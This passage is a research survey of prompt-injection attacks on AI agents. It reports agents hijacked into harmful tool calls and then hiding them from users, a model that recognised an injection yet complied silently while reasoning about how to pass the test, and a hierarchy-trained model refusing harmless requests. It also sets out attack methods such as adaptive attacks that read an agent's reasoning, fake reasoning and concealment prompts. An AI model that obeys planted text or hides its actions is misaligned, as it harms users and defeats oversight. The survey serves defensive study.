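More reasoning gave little protection when the rules were vague. An attacker who wanted harmful information could reword the request until answering it arguably broke no rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't make a vague law clear. ShadowLeak is probably another vague case, because the user's request was broad.

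A little reasoning can also help the attacker. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, attacks succeeded more often as reasoning effort increased, then less often. With very little reasoning, the model apparently couldn't follow the attacker's pattern.

Attackers can also try to stop the model from reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues' "Think Less" attack combined a prompt that discouraged reasoning with 64 examples of compliance. It made o1-mini reason much less and often raised the attack's success rate by more than 25 percentage points, while o1-preview resisted much better. Developers can watch for this attack because unusually short reasoning is easy to measure.

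Too much reasoning is harder to spot than too little. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in a typical case. The researchers suggest that the model was stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could cause deliberately ("nerd sniping"). A long chain of thought therefore doesn't guarantee a safe answer, though we can't conclude from this comparison that the extra reasoning caused the failures, since a confusing attack could produce both.

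According to the paper, a model can resist an attack only if it can separate its context into parts, rules exist for the situation, it knows those rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. The experiments show that reasoning helps with the last requirement. A model that mistakes planted text for its own thoughts has already failed to separate its context, so longer reasoning may not protect it.

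### Thinking budgets in open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning with a method called budget forcing, using budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the model reaches its budget, the software ends the thinking and prompts for a final answer. If the model tries to stop early, the software adds "Wait" so that the model continues.

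The prompt injection test used 500 cases from a dataset called SEP. Each case has a task, some text to work on, and an unrelated question hidden in that text. In one, the model must explain an American law on company accounts, and the text ends with a question about what books are made of. The model passes if it ignores the question. One model, QwQ-32B, passed about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% with 16,000.

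Wu and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow instructions in the text. With more reasoning, the model could recognise and apply that rule. The gain might be smaller for an agent without such a rule. Some of the gain may also come from the very low starting point, since stopping a reasoning model after 100 tokens probably interrupts it before it has understood the task.

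As in OpenAI's tests, extra reasoning made little difference when users directly asked for something harmful.

### The reversal

Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning itself, counting a failure if hostile content appeared anywhere in it, whatever the final answer. By this measure, longer reasoning made the results much worse. One 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 passed about 90% of the SEP cases with 100 tokens of reasoning and under 20% with 16,000.

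The paper explains this with the same formula that gives the chance of success over repeated attacks. If each token has at least a chance p of being hostile, whatever came before it, then a chain of L tokens has at least a 1 − (1 − p)^L chance of containing a hostile token. With p at one in ten thousand, this gives about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The chance can't fall as the chain grows, because a hostile token stays in the chain once the model has written it. But it needn't approach 100% if the model dismisses the planted text and never returns to it. If that happens after 1,000 tokens, the chance stays at about 10%, however long the chain gets.

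The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. When Wu and colleagues score the final answer, they get the same result as OpenAI. A model that considers the hidden question, and perhaps answers it in its reasoning, can still leave it out of the reply. That model would pass a check of its final answer but could fail a check of its reasoning.

For most hijackings, the final answer or action is what matters, and Wu and colleagues say the reversal is less of a practical concern for prompt injection. It matters more when the reasoning contains a secret and the attacker can read it. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. In a 2025 contest, people got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times.

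### Tools called during the reasoning

Hijacking is more serious when an agent can call tools while it thinks, because it can't take back an email it has already sent. Wu and colleagues tested this with 750 cases in which planted text tried to trigger a tool call. Their open models couldn't normally call tools while thinking, so the researchers told them in the prompt that they could and gave them a format for it. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning made an unsafe call rose from 0% to about 13%.

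This is a proof of concept. A model with a budget of 100 tokens has little room to write any call, so its perfect score may have little to do with good judgement. The models were also imitating tool use during reasoning, which they hadn't learned, and some may have written out a call only to consider it. Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the test on commercial models that use tools as they reason.

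### An attacker that reads the reasoning

By 2026, researchers were building attacks specifically for reasoning models. *AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first measured how well thinking protects against a fixed attack. This team is separate from the one behind StakeBench. Their dataset, IPI-3K, contains 3,691 records of agents doing ordinary multi-step tasks, and 277 tools that an attacker might want an agent to use, such as one for transferring money. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool.

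Qwen3-8B failed 19.4% of the time with thinking and 26.1% without it against the same standard attack, which combines several known tricks. The failure rate was about a quarter lower with thinking, a much smaller effect than the near-total protection in OpenAI's web-page test.

The researchers also used reasoning models to work out why attacks on Qwen3-8B failed. In 62% of the failures, the agent had treated the text as a security risk, a distraction or something unrelated to the task. Many of the other failures were less reassuring, such as the 10% in which the agent got the tool's arguments wrong. Hao and colleagues showed that a model's written reasons can be false, so the 62% is only a rough guide to how often thinking led the agent to notice the attack.

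AdapTools uses these explanations to improve its attacks. When an attack fails, a language model reads the agent's reasoning, identifies the objection and changes the attack strategy. These changes raised the success rate from about 35% after one round to 81% after five while the researchers were building their collection of strategies. AdapTools also picks a harmful tool that resembles the one the agent would probably use next, so that the call looks like part of the task.

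These are the success rates for the models that reason before acting, in percent:

| Model | Standard combined attack | AdapTools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 | 60.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 seemed almost immune to hijacking until the attack changed. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, failed 26.1% of the time against AdapTools, less often than two of the three reasoning models. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of thinking, because the models differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues don't report how Qwen3-8B did against AdapTools without thinking, so its advantage from thinking may have shrunk, disappeared or grown.

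The method gives a practical reason to hide an agent's reasoning from outsiders, because an attacker can learn what to fix from each explanation of why the agent refused.

### Claude with and without thinking

The largest set of paired results on recent models comes from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. In the table below, the first four rows are from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, and the last two are from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. In the computer-use tests, the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface. Each cell gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded with thinking and then without it, with no added safeguards:

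| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 / 45.3 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 50.7 / 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.3 / 10.4 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 40.0 / 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 / 17.4 | 7.1 / 6.2 | 31.5 / 17.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 5.9 / 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 2.3 / 6.0 | 0.93 / 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 3.7 / 4.3 |

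Thinking lowered the success rate in nine of the 18 pairs and raised it in the other nine. Many of the gaps are too small to mean much. But in the coding results for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, thinking cut the rate by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5.

The clearest result in the other direction is for Opus 4.8 in the browser, where at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking and in 60 without. A handful of unusual scenarios can't explain that gap, and Anthropic doesn't offer an explanation. Professional testers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the other models. If the testers worked mainly with thinking on, the attacks might be better suited to a model that thinks, but Anthropic doesn't state in the card which setting they used.

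The answer can also depend on whether one counts successful attempts or broken scenarios. In the computer-use test, attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded slightly more often with thinking than without. But over 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, attackers broke seven scenarios with thinking and nine without.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a Gray Swan test in which attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the model used extended thinking and 14.8% when it didn't. Anthropic wrote that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, and that this reversal didn't appear in its other tests of Opus 4.6. The company couldn't investigate further because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses.

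In the same card, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows the same split as Opus 4.8. Extended thinking made it easier to hijack in computer use, by a wider margin than for Opus 4.8, with single attempts succeeding 41.8% of the time with thinking and 19.0% without. In coding, thinking lowered the success rate from 31.6% to 18.3%.

On Gray Swan's test, too, the direction of the effect varied by model. With 100 attempts, thinking lowered the attack success rate from 14.4% to 9.6% on Opus 4.8 and from 20.7% to 15.9% on Sonnet 4.6, but raised it from 4.8% to 6.0% on Opus 4.7. The test has only 19 scenarios, so differences this small are weak evidence in either direction.

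These pairs all come from one company's models, and they compare thinking with no thinking. They don't show what happens when a model that already thinks is made to think for longer.

### Time to notice and time to be persuaded

The usual argument for longer reasoning is that it gives the agent more chances to notice that an instruction conflicts with the user's request. The counterargument is that the planted text stays in the context and can influence every new token, so longer reasoning also gives the agent more chances to be persuaded by it.

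A simple model combines the two. Suppose an agent that acts at once obeys the planted text with probability b. If it thinks first, each step of thought has a chance n of leading it to reject the text for good and a chance a of leading it to accept the text for good. After L steps, the probability of a hijack is

P(hijack) = b(1 − a − n)^L + [a ÷ (a + n)] × [1 − (1 − a − n)^L]

The first term covers agents that are still undecided, and it shrinks towards zero as L grows. The probability of a hijack then approaches a ÷ (a + n), which doesn't depend on the agent's first reaction. Longer thinking therefore helps only when the agent's considered judgement is better than its first reaction. If b is 18%, n is 9% and a is 1%, long thinking lowers the hijack rate to 10%. With the same b, if n is 6% and a is 3%, it raises the rate to 33%.

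The model is a simplification, because real agents can reverse a decision more than once, but it fits the pattern in the experiments. An instruction to print an irrelevant word gives the agent almost no reason to obey, so *a* is close to zero and enough reasoning defeats the attack. A payload that looks like part of the user's task gives the agent more reason to obey. Without thinking, Opus 4.8 was hijacked at nearly the same rate in coding and in the browser, and thinking moved the two rates in opposite directions. The two tests used different attacks, so the attacks' persuasiveness is only one possible explanation.

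Training might improve the judgement a model reaches after reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. It proposes that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so training on attacks first can make the same amount of reasoning more protective. Claude's browser results don't fit this pattern well. Without thinking, Opus 4.8 was much more robust than Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, but thinking made it far more vulnerable and barely affected the other two.

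Noticing the conflict isn't always enough, either, since agents can voice doubts and go ahead anyway, as Nakash and colleagues found.

The effect also depends on whether the agent spends the extra time reasoning or acting. More reasoning before it sends an email gives it more chances to reconsider, but more tool calls may bring in new hostile text and include an action it can't undo. Raising an agent's effort setting could increase both reasoning and tool calls. To get the benefit without the added exposure, a developer could require the agent to reason before each risky action and limit the number of actions it can take.

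## A public contest in which the hijacking had to stay hidden

The security firm Gray Swan ran a public contest in which participants usually had to make an agent do something harmful and then give the user a final reply with no sign of it. They succeeded against all 13 models, in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How the contest worked

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks, of which 8,648 succeeded. Prizes totalled $40,000. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest. Anthropic, whose models performed best, had proposed it, but participants saw the models under random names, so they could not easily favour one company.

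Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as email and shopping services, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. The published success rates leave out four pilot scenarios. The harmful action always resembled the agent's task. In one scenario, a user asks for any urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, the user asks for a five-star product review, and the attacker wants the agent to post one star and report that it posted five.

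Software checked whether the harmful action had happened. A language model then scored the final reply on up to three criteria, such as whether it revealed the planted instruction. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, two checked only the reply, and seven checked only the action. A successful attack in those seven doesn't show that the user would have missed the hijacking.

An attack could also count as "hidden" if the agent told the user what it had done but gave a false reason. In one coding scenario, the agent had to run a destructive command and describe it as clean-up that the project recommended.

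### Low rates and many attempts

The win rates understate how often the agents did the harmful thing, because many of those attempts then failed the check on the reply. These are percentages for four of the models. The middle column is approximate, and for the Claude models it follows from the other two:

| Model | Attempts that won | Attempts with the harmful action | Share of those that also passed the reply check |
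|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 16 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | 3 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 24 |

Opus 4.5 was therefore hijacked about four times as often as its win rate suggests. It didn't necessarily warn the user in the other three-quarters of those hijackings, since a reply could also fail by omitting the false explanation that the scenario required.

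Participants beat every model because they could keep trying. They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, and 0.5% of them, or about 60, succeeded. These successes covered only 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), while the formula for independent attempts predicts about 80%, perhaps because participants concentrated on the scenarios they could win. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Wins accumulated at a fairly constant rate. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a post on Gray Swan's website, concludes that more effort always produced more successful attacks. The steady rate doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and participants could win repeatedly with small changes to one attack. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person's template, which presented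 the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, won in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Fake reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, at 4.3% of attempts. Participants ordered the agent to act silently in nearly 120,000 attempts, and 3.0% of these succeeded, slightly below the contest's overall rate of 3.2%. Participants often combined strategies and chose their own targets, so these small differences aren't a reliable ranking of the strategies. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that hijackings stay hidden because the attacker explicitly orders the agent to keep quiet.

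The contest gave attackers more help than they would usually have. They saw the whole conversation up to the planted text, knew which action they needed the agent to take, and could try again immediately. The companies' protective filters were off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the success rates an upper bound for attacks on a single turn of an agent's work. However, most of the models ran without extended thinking, and turning it on has made some Claude models easier to hijack.

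### Attacks that worked on other models

To test whether attacks that worked on one model would work on others, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. On Opus 4.5, 2.5% worked, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. At least a third of the attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 had already worked on it in the contest.

Attacks carried over much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the strongest models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The people who beat Opus 4.5 may also have written better attacks in general, which could explain part of the pattern. Either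 way, an attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses has a reason to practise on the strongest one available.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same asymmetry, but it is not independent confirmation because CAISI staff helped write the paper.

### Capability and newer models

More capable models were only slightly harder to beat. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attackers' win rate and the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attackers won 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude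 that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

Newer models do far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its contests, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks chosen because they carried over well. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and 24% to 53% of the time against most of the others.

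The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 isn't directly comparable with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5, because contestants adjusted their attacks to Opus 4.5 as they went, while the benchmark replays attacks that people wrote for other models. Anthropic also notes that models tend to do worse on the benchmark if they were targets in the contests that supplied its attacks.

### Hijackings that the agent reports

The contest rewarded concealment, so it can't show how often a hijacking stays hidden when the attacker makes no special effort. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured this on AgentDojo by splitting the attack success rate in two:

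Attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

A successful attack is covert if the final reply gives the user no chance to notice it, and overt otherwise. GPT-4o labelled each success after reading the user's task, the attacker's goal and the final reply. It marked a success as overt if the reply mentioned a name, address or action that belonged only to the attack, and marked doubtful cases as covert. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, GPT-4o counted 198 as covert and human reviewers counted 201, but the paper doesn't report how often the two agreed on individual cases.

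The researchers tested four models with four existing attacks and no defence. Of the 2,087 successful hijackings, about 48% left no trace in the reply. The share depended heavily on the attack. In the table below, the first figure is the percentage of successful attacks that left no trace, and the figure in brackets is the attack success rate:

| Model | AgentDojo's stock message | Forged chat messages | New attack by Lee and colleagues |
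|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 79 (37.6) | 48 (17.1) | 65 (55.4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 (22.0) | 8 (32.1) | 73 (32.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 (19.6) | 8 (17.5) | 47 (38.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 (41.8) | not tested | 80 (47.8) |

Forged messages and the new attack succeeded about equally often on Llama 3.3, but the agent reported most of the hijackings by forged messages and hid most of those by the new attack. The difference was even larger on InjecAgent, where all 250 successful hijackings by forged messages were visible in Llama's reply, compared with 52 of 213 for the new attack.

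Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent does after the attacker's task. An agent that stops there tends to describe the attack in its reply, because that is what it has just done, while one that returns to the user's request tends to write about that instead. The agent had returned to the user's task in 67.7% of covert successes, while 70.9% of overt successes ended with the attack. The agent left no trace in about 68% of the hijackings where it returned to the user's task and 29% of those where it didn't.

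An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers extended each existing attack with a request to return to the user's task. With forged messages on Llama 3.3, the share of attacks that left no trace rose from 8% to 70%. The agent could conceal an attack just by finishing the user's task, as a well-behaved agent would, without being told to deceive anyone.

The new attack combines that request with a claim to come from the user. It produced the most covert successes on all four models. The table shows that its successes were more likely to stay hidden than the stock message's on Llama 3.3, but not on the other three models, where it had more covert successes because it succeeded more often. AgentDojo's stock message already tells the agent to return to the user's task afterwards, which probably explains why attacks using it were so hard to notice.

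Some defences reduced hijackings without making the remaining ones easier to see. Task Shield, for example, checks whether each tool call serves the user's request before allowing it. On Qwen3-235B, it cut the new attack's success rate from 55.4% to 11.2%, but 96% of the remaining successes left no trace, up from 65%. When the same model was given a warning to ignore instructions in tool results, it was hijacked about as often as without it, but only 37% of the hijackings left no trace. The warning didn't have this effect on the other three models.

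All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the shares may not apply to current agents.

### Instructions that fit alongside the user's task

An attack that lets the agent finish the user's task may also be more likely to succeed. In August 2026, an independent experimenter published preliminary results from more than 4,000 trials on 42 models. Each trial used four messages: a system prompt naming a tool, a question from the user, the model's call to the tool, and the tool's result with planted text at the end. In the simplest version, the user asked about the weather and the planted text was a request for a meaningless code word.

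Models complied in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%) when they could add the code word to their answer, but in only 33 of 96 (34.4%) when they had to give it instead of an answer. Making the second instruction more forceful raised compliance only slightly, to 38.5%. These 96 trials appear to cover only 16 of the models, all large open-weight ones. The finding resembles the effect of goal similarity in the web-shopping tests, but here the attacker's goal was equally irrelevant in both conditions, which differed in whether the user still got an answer.

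The 88.5% is not a good estimate for harmful attacks. Including a code word doesn't harm the user, and a model might do it with little reasoning. In another version, the planted text contained an instruction for a customer-service agent to issue a $500 refund, which the agent could do while still answering the user. It issued the refund in 34 of 144 trials (23.6%). Wording mattered more in this version. A calm note presented as coming from the system succeeded in 24 of 48 trials, compared with 9 of 48 for a forceful note with an explicit instruction to ignore the agent's refund policy.

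Some models recognised the attack but did not tell the user. The largest Qwen3.5 model identified the planted text as a prompt injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 trials. It never told the user and complied in 39 trials, so it must have both recognised the attack and complied in at least 15. In its reasoning, it sometimes tried to work out which response would pass the test. The meaningless code word made the test easy to recognise, so a real attack might have produced a different result. MiniMax-M3 noticed the injection in 81 of 87 trials and complied in only 5, but told the user in 32.

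### What a user can catch by reading the reply

About half of the successful attacks in the AgentDojo tests left signs in the final reply that a user could have noticed, before Lee and colleagues tried to make the attacks harder to see. Real users would probably catch fewer, because a reply counted as overt if it mentioned an unfamiliar account number, which someone skimming a long summary could easily miss. Neither the contest nor the AgentDojo study asked real users to spot a hijacking.

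The reply also comes too late to stop an email or a payment. If it mentions the hijacking, the user might still be able to cancel a transfer or change a password, but can't undo the theft of data.

A suspicious user could check the record of tool calls, although Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A short list of emails sent, payments made and files changed would be easier to read. The software around the agent could compile this list directly from the tool calls, so the user wouldn't have to rely on what the hijacked agent reported. The user would still have to recognise which actions were wrong, which would be difficult if they looked like part of the task, as they did in the contest.

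## Training models to rank instructions by their source

A user who reads the agent's reply finds out about a hijacking late, if at all, so AI companies also train their models not to obey planted text. Recent models resist such text much better than older ones. When OpenAI tested two of its models on attacks from Gray Swan's contests, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against the newer GPT-6 Astra.

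### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), an OpenAI paper, compares the language models of its day to an operating system that gives all programs, even untrusted ones, full control of the machine. Real operating systems avoid this by giving programs different levels of privilege. The paper proposes the same for instructions, with the developer's system prompt at the top, the user's messages below it and tool results at the bottom. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more privilege.

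A model has to learn privileges from examples, whereas an operating system enforces them in code. For example, trainers might start with a user's request to summarize an email about a meeting moved to Thursday, and a good summary of that email. They then add an instruction to the email to forward a password-reset message, but keep the original summary as the correct answer. The model learns to respond as if the added instruction weren't there.

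In other examples, the instructions are compatible. The system prompt might ask for replies in Spanish and the user for a poem, and the correct answer is a poem in Spanish. Without such examples, a model could do well in training by ignoring everyone except the developer.

The model can't ignore tool results either, because the new meeting day appears only in the email and the summary would be wrong without it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a whole task and receives a score. The agent in this example should get full marks only if it reports the right day and forwards nothing.

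Facts and orders are sometimes hard to separate. An agent could mistake the demand on the payment site that Zscaler found for a fact about the software. Users also want agents to follow some of the instructions in tool results. In 2024, OpenAI trained models to ignore every instruction in web pages and other tool results, but a coding agent that has to install a program needs the installation steps in the program's README.

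OpenAI applied the training to GPT-3.5. The model resisted attacks better, including types not in the training examples, and lost little general ability. But it refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

### OpenAI's current version

The Model Spec, OpenAI's current rules for its models, keeps the ranking and gives tool results no authority of their own. A model should follow an instruction in a document only if the developer or user has told it to, and this rule covers the README. OpenAI describes training GPT-6 Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how the rules apply, and teaching it common sense for agents and how to recognise injections. The training is meant to develop judgement that the model can apply in new situations.

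One of OpenAI's tests gives an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent can reach only a simulated message board, where posts urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't indicate how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use. If the company made those revisions while trying the test on Sol, the comparison would also be biased in Astra's favour.

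OpenAI also publishes scores for the hierarchy itself. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. It failed against about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect ones.

That need not contradict the finding that agents obey the user's prompt far more often than a file. The comparisons by Guo and colleagues and by Sehwag and colleagues used instructions that a user would usually be entitled to give, whereas a direct attack on the hierarchy sets the user against the developer's rules. The two scores also probably come from different sets of attacks, in which case the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of where an attack appears.

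### Authority that comes from a label

Ordinary training also reinforces the ranking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in typical training data, the model nearly always follows the system prompt. A model that picks up this pattern learns to trust text labeled as system or user and to distrust text labeled as tool output, even without examples designed to teach the ranking.

The software around the model assigns those labels and can get them wrong. If a stranger's text gets a privileged label, the training helps the attacker, because the model has learned to give text with that label more influence. The paper therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement. The influence of privileged labels would help explain why Chang and colleagues' forged chat messages worked so much better than plain text. It may also explain why GPT-5.4 obeyed a payload more often when it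 was in a tool's description than when it was in the tool's output.

### Training on pairs of answers

StruQ, a related method that academic researchers published in 2024, specifically targets injections. The developer uses reserved markers to separate the instruction from the data in the input, and a filter deletes any of these markers that appear in the data. The researchers fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

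StruQ raises the probability of the good answer, but nothing in its training directly penalises the bad one. Its successor, SecAlign, uses both. For each input with a planted instruction, the trainers collect a good answer, which responds to the user, and a bad answer, which responds to the attacker. They train the model to prefer the good one by minimising this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) ÷ p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) ÷ p₀(bad))])

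Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer after reading the input, and p₀ is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before training. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how much a change from p₀ to p counts. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely or the bad answer becomes less likely.

Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the good answer twice as likely and the bad answer a tenth as likely, the bracket becomes log 20 and the loss drops to about 0.05.

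The method could also make a model less useful. Only the ratio matters, so the loss is just as low if the good answer becomes half as likely and the bad answer a fortieth as likely. Developers therefore have to check that the model still does its normal work well. StruQ and SecAlign reported little or no loss on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following. That is reassuring for a chatbot, but the test doesn't cover long tasks with tools, where an agent may need to follow a checklist in a shared file.

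Meta has released open-weight models trained with SecAlign++, an improved version of SecAlign. Its researchers put the planted instruction sometimes before and sometimes after the real data, so that the model couldn't learn to ignore whatever came last. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, reports that this training cut the attack success rate on InjecAgent from 53.8% to 0.5%, although attackers who optimise against such defences succeed far more often.

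### Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two settings

The companies that sell the leading models rarely publish their training recipes in such detail, but their system cards give attack success rates, which can vary widely for a single model. According to manveerc, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that automated attacks never succeeded in coding. In computer use, they succeeded 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts, even with every safeguard on.

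Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, showed a similar split. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it failed every time in coding. In computer use without safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. These percentages probably come from just 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, because 11 out of 14 is 78.6% and 8 out of 14 is 57.1%. Sonnet 4.6's 50% would then be seven scenarios.

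manveerc argues that coding is safer because code and terminal output have a fixed structure, which makes a planted instruction easy to detect. Anthropic's later results count against this. In its card for Opus 4.8, attacks on the same Sonnet 4.6, with thinking on and no safeguards, succeeded 12.7% of the time in coding and 12.0% in computer use. The model hadn't changed, so the test must have. The original 0% seems to have reflected weak attacks more than anything safe about coding.

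### Rates with and without safeguards

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 separates what the model resists by itself from what added safeguards stop. In coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser, Anthropic tested "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with thinking on, first without safeguards and then with them:

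| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 / 2.09 | 7.14 / 5.11 | 31.5 / 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 / 0.09 | 2.25 / 1.46 | 0.93 / 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 29.7 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 / 0.18 | 0.54 / 0.25 | 3.70 / 0 |

Mythos 5's perfect browser score depends on the safeguards. Without them, attackers succeeded in nearly a third of attempts. Against its predecessor, Mythos Preview, they succeeded in 5.9%. The two results appear to come from the same test, since Opus 4.8 has identical scores in both sets. A newly trained model can therefore be less resistant to attacks than an earlier one.

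The probes helped less, and their effect varied by model. In coding, they cut successful attempts on Opus 5 from about 45 in 8,000 to 14, but on Mythos 5 only from about 36 to 33. Attacks subtle enough to fool a well-trained model may sometimes fool the probes too.

Attackers who keep trying can still succeed. In coding, they had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. With probes, they succeeded in four. In computer use, all successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios, with or without probes.

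These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the three settings, because the attackers differed as well as the settings. Anthropic gives good reasons to expect trouble in the browser, where any page, advertisement or script can carry instructions and the agent can take many kinds of action. But the browser attacks were also written by professional testers, who had 10 attempts per scenario, whereas an automated attacker called Shade handled the other two settings. For coding, Shade practised on earlier models before attacking the new ones, so the rates don't show how well it would do after practising on Opus 5 itself.

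### Comparisons between companies

Gray Swan's benchmark is the nearest thing to a common test. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had nearly perfect scores on it. The replacement in the Opus 5 card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic's later test of Fable 5.1 used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra used 1,810, so those two sets are probably almost the same. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts:

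| Model | 1,130 attacks | About 1,800 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | 27.0 |

Astra's 8.5% comes from the larger set and Opus 5's 2.0% from the smaller one. Comparing them would exaggerate the gap, because both models with scores on both sets did worse on the larger one. On the larger set, Astra was a little less than twice as easy to hijack as Opus 5. Safeguards don't explain Claude's lead, because Anthropic tested its models without them and OpenAI tested Astra with them. The other companies' models ran through their public services, which may include safeguards.

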